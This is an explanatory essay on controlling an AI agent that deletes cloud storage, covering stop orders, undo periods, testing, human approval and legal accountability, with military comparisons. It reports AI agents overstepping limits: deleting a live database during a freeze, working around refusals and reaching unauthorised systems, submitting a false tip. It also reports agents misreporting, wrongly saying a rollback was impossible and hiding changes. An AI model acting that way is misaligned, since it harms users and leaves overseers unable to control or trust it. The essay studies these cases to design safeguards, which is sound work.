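The agent should instead copy every account, compare the copies with the originals, switch the website to the new database and keep the old one for two weeks. If the agent stops partway, the website can still use the old database before the switch or the new one after it. Customers may change their details during the copying, so the system also has to copy those changes to the new database before the switch.

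A checkpoint is a point where the work can safely stop. The program records what it has finished there, so an engineer or another agent can continue without guessing. Between checkpoints, many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. An ordinary stop order should therefore mean that the agent starts no new step and finishes or reverses the current one. But if an agent is sending customer data to an intruder, the company should cut the agent's connection immediately and repair any half-finished work later.

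Deletion can also have a built-in delay. The provider disconnects a volume and marks it as deleted, but erases the data only after a set period. This leaves time to reverse the decision, as the long flight did for bombers. The delay works even if nobody can reach the agent, because an engineer can restore the volume directly through the provider.

An undo period has to last longer than people take to notice a mistake. Railway's 48 hours would help a company whose website fails immediately, but not one that checks on its agent only through a monthly report. Delaying deletion also postpones part of the saving, since the provider may charge for the data until it is gone. An undo period cannot reverse exposure, because withdrawing a private file that an agent has published does not remove the copies strangers have already made.

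### Reaching sub-agents and queued jobs

Closing the main agent may leave its sub-agents running. A queued request can also run after the program that submitted it has closed. If a stop order had to pass from the main agent to each sub-agent, one failed connection or a summary that omitted the order could let the deletions continue.

The company should apply the stop at the deletion tool, through which every request must pass. One way is to number the holds:

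1. The tool stamps each request with the number of the latest hold, say 7, when it accepts the request into the queue.
2. An engineer orders a hold, and the number becomes 8.
3. The tool refuses all new requests and cancels every waiting request stamped 7.
4. It asks the provider to cancel any deletions that have not begun, and gives the engineer a list of those it could not stop.
5. When the head of infrastructure lifts the hold, requests stamped 7 remain void. The agent has to submit them again, and the tool has to repeat every check.

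Without the last step, a hundred old requests might run as soon as someone lifted the hold. The engineer may have fixed the problem that prompted the hold without knowing that the queue still contained requests caused by that problem. The provider's list matters too, because "stopped" should mean that nothing is still running, not just that the agent has received the order.

### The Replit database

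In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a service for writing and hosting programs. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. By his account on X, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. The agent reported losing records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

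When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, panicked and run a database command without permission. That account is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's explanation. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The company began to separate development and production databases automatically, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risk to their code.

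Lemkin and Masad largely agreed about the deletion itself. Lemkin's wider complaint was that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and Masad's promise of a planning mode suggests that the complaint was fair. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, with no control at the database to enforce it.

The mistaken advice about the rollback was also dangerous, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten what was left. People who may need to recall an agent's work should know how to restore the data themselves and should have practised it.

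### Contact lost after 40 deletions

Suppose a faulty test program has left 100 useless volumes in the test account. The head of infrastructure signs a special permission that lets the storage agent delete them all in one night, before 6:00 a.m., and waives the seven-day warning and the separate backup. Before each deletion, the tool queries the company's permission server to check whether the permission is current and whether anyone has ordered a hold.

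At 1:40 the network fails. The tool has sent 40 deletion requests, and the provider has confirmed 39. The tool queries the permission server about the 41st volume and gets no response, so it sends no further requests. The remaining 60 volumes can stay because the volumes do not depend on one another. If several volumes had held parts of one database, the tool should have treated them as a single item and checked them all before deleting any.

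The 40th volume needs more care, because the provider may have deleted it without the confirmation getting through. *ADF-EA* (2026) describes a system for tracking agents' actions and discusses a similar case, in which a device accepts an order to heat something but the temperature reading is out of date. The system treats the heating as unverified until it has a fresh reading. Even good evidence that the heating failed does not by itself permit another attempt. The storage tool should likewise find out whether the 40th volume still exists and, if it does, check that it still has permission before sending the request again.

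At 1:50 the network returns for 20 seconds and fails again. The tool does nothing, because it requires 15 minutes of continuous contact before it resumes. At 2:00 a tester phones an engineer to say that some of the volumes contain clues to the program's fault, and the engineer orders a hold. When the network returns at 2:10, the tool receives the hold and cancels the waiting requests. The engineer can restore the deleted volumes that the tester wants, and the tool has not touched the other 60.

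If nobody had ordered a hold, the tool would have fetched the latest permission at 2:25 and checked the remaining volumes again. If someone had attached three of them to a server in the meantime, it would have kept those three and deleted the other 57. If the network had stayed down until 7:00, the special permission would have expired, and the head of infrastructure would have had to approve the remaining work again.

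### The storage agent's lost-contact clause

The company adds this clause to the permission:

> Before each deletion, the deletion tool must confirm with the permission server that this permission is current and that deletions are not on hold. If it gets no answer, it must stop sending requests. Lost contact never gives the agent additional authority. The tool may resume only after 15 minutes of continuous contact, and must then fetch the latest permission and check every remaining volume again. It must find out what happened to any unconfirmed deletion before it sends another request for that volume. A hold applies to all sub-agents and cancels every waiting request. Deleted volumes must remain recoverable for 45 days, and any engineer may restore one.

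The 45 days are longer than the gap between monthly reports. If the agent wrongly deletes a volume the day after one report, the head of infrastructure may not learn of it until the next, but still has about two weeks to recover it. This means the company pays for six more weeks of storage for each volume. An attacker who blocks the permission server can stop the cleanup, but that only adds to the storage bill. The tool should alert an engineer if the server has not responded for an hour.

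## Training, human approval and accountability

The storage agent's permission now covers scope, approval, conditions, verification, expiry and lost contact. An army would not rely on a document that long to control what soldiers do under fire. Soldiers follow rules of engagement partly because they have practised them, know what their commander wants and expect an investigation if something goes wrong. A company that relies on an agent needs substitutes for all three.

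### How soldiers learn the rules

Every country must train its forces to comply with the law of armed conflict. Cole and colleagues designed their handbook for exercises and war games as well as real operations. They tested drafts for three years in workshops and naval courses. They also included formats for pocket cards, since many countries have none of their own.

A rules of engagement card has room for only a few sentences. British soldiers in Northern Ireland carried a yellow card with instructions to shoot only as a last resort and, in most cases, to give a warning first. But a sentry cannot learn from a card how to tell a suicide bomber from a driver with bad brakes. In scenario training, an instructor might drive too fast towards a practice checkpoint, leaving the soldiers a few seconds to signal, block the road or open fire. The instructor then repeats the exercise with small changes,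 such as a child in the back seat, and the soldiers discuss what they did. Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that armies should rely more on this kind of practice and less on written rules.

Soldiers also need to know the purpose of a rule. In his 2009 directive in Afghanistan, General McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses and explained that the force could not win if it alienated the population. "I cannot prescribe the appropriate use of force for every condition," he wrote, and he expected troops to act on his intent. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) gives evidence for his reasoning from Iraq, where a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two extra attacks in the district over the next two weeks.

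### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

McChrystal's directive offers a rare chance to measure whether tighter rules change what soldiers do. Felter and Shapiro used records kept by ISAF, the NATO-led force, from January 2009 to January 2010 to calculate how many civilians ISAF killed or wounded per combat incident. The rate fell from about one civilian for every 25 incidents before the directive to about one for every 50 afterwards. The rate is a better measure than the total because fighting increased that summer, so the total could have risen even if the troops were being more careful.

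The study had no control group, but the insurgents' figure provides a rough comparison. It stayed at about 0.15 throughout, which makes it less likely that a general change in the fighting explains ISAF's improvement. However, the data came from ISAF itself, and units under pressure to avoid civilian casualties have a reason to underreport them. Felter had also led an ISAF advisory team that helped promote the policy.

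The improvement also began in late May, weeks before McChrystal issued the directive on 2 July. Felter and Shapiro link it to the emphasis ISAF's commander was already placing on civilian casualties. The figures are therefore good evidence that commanders can change conduct, but they don't show how much of the change came from the written rules and how much from that emphasis.

Many soldiers thought the policy put them in danger. In one case, a Ranger platoon came under fire from a building whose walls were too thick for its weapons, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon asked for a helicopter to fire a missile, but its superiors refused and told it to withdraw. A British soldier complained that "we are not allowed to shoot back", although none of the directives explicitly took away the right to self-defence. When General Petraeus revised the directive in 2010, he made protecting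 troops and Afghans equal moral imperatives.

War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* argues that the critics were wrong about the danger to soldiers. If the limits had caused many soldiers' deaths, deaths in firefights should have risen, but the adjusted rate was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Over roughly the same years, the number of civilians killed by ISAF fell by 69%. These figures are evidence against a large and lasting increase in risk. But comparing 2006 with 2012 could miss a temporary rise in 2009 and 2010, when soldiers complained most, and better equipment or medical care might have hidden some of the added danger.

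Restraint is easier to demand from an AI agent than from a soldier, because the agent faces no danger when it holds back. The objections will come from people waiting for its work. An engineer who finds the storage agent too cautious may give it a more powerful credential, so the company still has to explain its rules to its staff.

### Testing in place of exercises

A company can test an agent more often than an army can put a soldier through exercises. In one evening, it could run the storage agent on hundreds of copies of the test account, each containing a different trap, such as customer invoices in a volume labelled "temporary". Because the copies are disposable, the agent can actually delete data during the tests.

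An agent that passes every test may still break a rule later. If it breaks a rule with probability p in each test, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But at 20 deletions a night, a 1% failure rate would mean one bad request every five nights on average, and the deletion tool would have to block it.

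The results may also stop applying when the company changes the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This update reduced the behavior, but a company cannot assume that every update will be an improvement.

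Test results also depend on how the test is designed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives rates of destructive behaviour of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6 in coding tasks where Anthropic supplied the beginning of the model's response. Such rates are useful for comparing the models but do not predict how often either would destroy something in ordinary work.

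A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for military agents. Operators would occasionally issue small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot tell from routine commands, then divide the change in the agent's behaviour by the change they intended. A result of 1 means the agent complied fully, while a result near 0 means it acknowledged the correction and carried on as before.

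Sahoo illustrates this with an invented surveillance mission. A commander tells a drone to ignore a false target, but the drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere and scores 0.4. The proposal has no field results, but a company could easily try a version of it. For example, an engineer could put the storage agent on hold at an unannounced time each month and check that the deletions stop.

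### Agents that work around a refusal

In October 2026, Anthropic described what its models had done on real websites and servers during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
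- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it is changing its training to make them less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report therefore does not show how common the problem is. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

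A soldier normally understands a refusal as a decision, but an agent may treat it as a technical problem to solve. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt. The storage agent could do something similar after the deletion tool refuses a request.

The response to a blocked action varies by product. In auto mode, Claude may look for a safer way to proceed, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic is stricter in its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

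The storage agent can carry on after an ordinary refusal. But if it then tries to delete the same volume through another credential, the company should end the run immediately, because an agent that has tried one way around the rules may try others.

### Approving every action

A company could avoid standing permissions by having a person approve each action. To test how well this works, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers handle a coding agent's approval requests in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the program never ran the command.

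Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than engineers working on a live system. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the results fit what users do in practice, which is to reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also come up less often and give a reviewer more to think about.

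Adding a human check after the automatic one would have caught few additional commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have rejected about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's.

Constant prompts can also lead users to grant broader permissions than anyone intended. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Auto mode now sets these broad rules aside.

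Published error rates for auto mode vary widely with the test:

| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened auto mode | 7% |
| Commands planted in the paid testers' sessions | 11% |
| Anthropic's earlier figure for real use | 17% |
| Independent test on ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which tested an earlier version of auto mode. Its tasks made clear what the user wanted but left the limits vague, such as which targets the agent could act on. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the test used 128 scenarios and that many risky changes went unreviewed because the agent made them by editing files. Using a second model to make up for a vague permission is therefore risky, since the reviewing model also has to guess if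 nobody has decided which volumes the storage agent may delete.

Automatic review can still save human attention for the cases that need it. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's earlier rates, auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It would therefore block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. A person would review about 48 requests instead of 10,000, but about two dangerous actions would go through.

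That person may trust the automatic reviewer too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who used it did worse at monitoring than those without it. The computer's users missed events that it failed to point out, and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate. The Patriot crew in Iraq faced a similar danger when its computer labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile.

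For the storage agent, a person should approve the permission and any exceptions, while the tool checks each deletion. A manager reviewing an exception should see the evidence, such as a volume's owner and last use, before the agent's recommendation. The company can also measure the manager's attention with a test modeled on Anthropic's experiment. Once a month, the company could add a request that the manager should reject, with the tool set to delete nothing if the manager approves it.

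### Who answers for a wrong deletion

Fear of punishment affects soldiers even when nobody goes to prison. A Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that a major reason his troops complied with the Afghan directives was that they feared getting their unit in trouble: "We did not want to be responsible for shutting down the Task Force". Commanders may also be guilty under military law if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing to stop or punish them.

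A company can shut down or replace an agent, and a developer can train the next version differently, but there is little reason to expect these threats to deter an agent the way prison deters a soldier. Responsibility therefore has to rest with the people and companies who can change the permission, the tools or the model.

The law is moving in this direction. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on false information about fares from the airline's chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that somebody else shares the blame.

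The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of negligence. It covers the destruction of people's private data but not of data used for professional purposes, so it would not help a company that lost its own business records.

Such a company would usually have to rely on its contracts. Software suppliers often cap their liability at roughly the previous year's fees. If the storage agent destroyed a customer's archive, the company might owe the customer far more than it could recover from the model's developer or the cloud provider.

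These rules mostly decide which company pays. They do not settle who inside the company should have prevented the mistake, and people can easily blame each other afterwards. Amazon blamed a user's settings for the AWS outage, while PocketOS and its hosting provider disagreed about what the provider's tokens allowed. Sahoo divides responsibility for military agents among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. A company can make a more specific list before anything goes wrong:

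| Failure | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The permission allows a deletion that it should have forbidden | The head of infrastructure |
| The tool carries out a deletion that the permission forbids | The engineer who maintains the tool |
| The protected list omits an important volume | The colleague responsible for records |
| A new model behaves worse than the old one | The engineer who approved the change |

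Each person needs enough authority and time to do the job. It would be unfair to blame an engineer for approving a new model if a manager had refused to pay for the tests. The company should also be more lenient with people who report their own mistakes promptly, because a harsh response would discourage others from reporting theirs.

### Two late reports

The US Department of Defense requires a commander who learns of a possible war crime to report it up the chain of command immediately. Soldiers often know at once that something has gone wrong because they or their comrades were there. Military reports can still be false. After Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in Haditha in November 2005, the Marine Corps first said that a roadside bomb had killed 15 civilians. The truth came out because survivors and journalists challenged that account.

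In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The other incident involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a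 false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, and that it had never reached investigators.

The harm was small, but if the site had forwarded the tip, detectives could have spent almost three months on a false lead. Prompt disclosure depends on prompt detection, which is difficult when agents do so much of their work unobserved. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July and found most of the cases in its October report that way.

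Such reviews can miss serious cases, as an earlier search did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The company found no further cases as severe.

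A company can't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. In simulations, Anthropic has observed agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he could not restore the database it had deleted. The deletion tool should therefore keep a log that the agent cannot edit, and immediately check each deletion against the permission.

Some reports have legal deadlines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach and gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours begin only when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a company that checks its logs once a quarter can report a breach months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

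### The storage agent's accountability clause

The company adds this clause to the permission:

> The agent must pass the company's tests again before anyone changes its model, its instructions or the deletion tool. An engineer must order an unannounced hold every month and confirm that deletions stop. If the agent tries to delete anything without the deletion tool, the company must end the run and suspend this permission. The tool must log every request, check and deletion in a record the agent cannot change, and a program must compare that record with this permission every hour. Anyone who finds a wrong deletion must tell the volume's owner and the head of infrastructure within 24 hours, even if the cause is unknown. The head of infrastructure answers for what this permission allows, and the engineer who maintains the tool answers for enforcing it.

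The 24-hour deadline applies even when the cause is unknown, because the owner may need to act before anyone finds it. An owner who learns on Tuesday that a volume has disappeared can get it restored before Wednesday's test, even though an engineer may need another week to find out why the agent deleted it. The hourly comparison catches deletions that break the written rules, but not deletions that the rules allow and should have forbidden. The company depends on the owner to notice and report those, so every warning and deletion notice should include the name and phone number of a person who can restore the volume.
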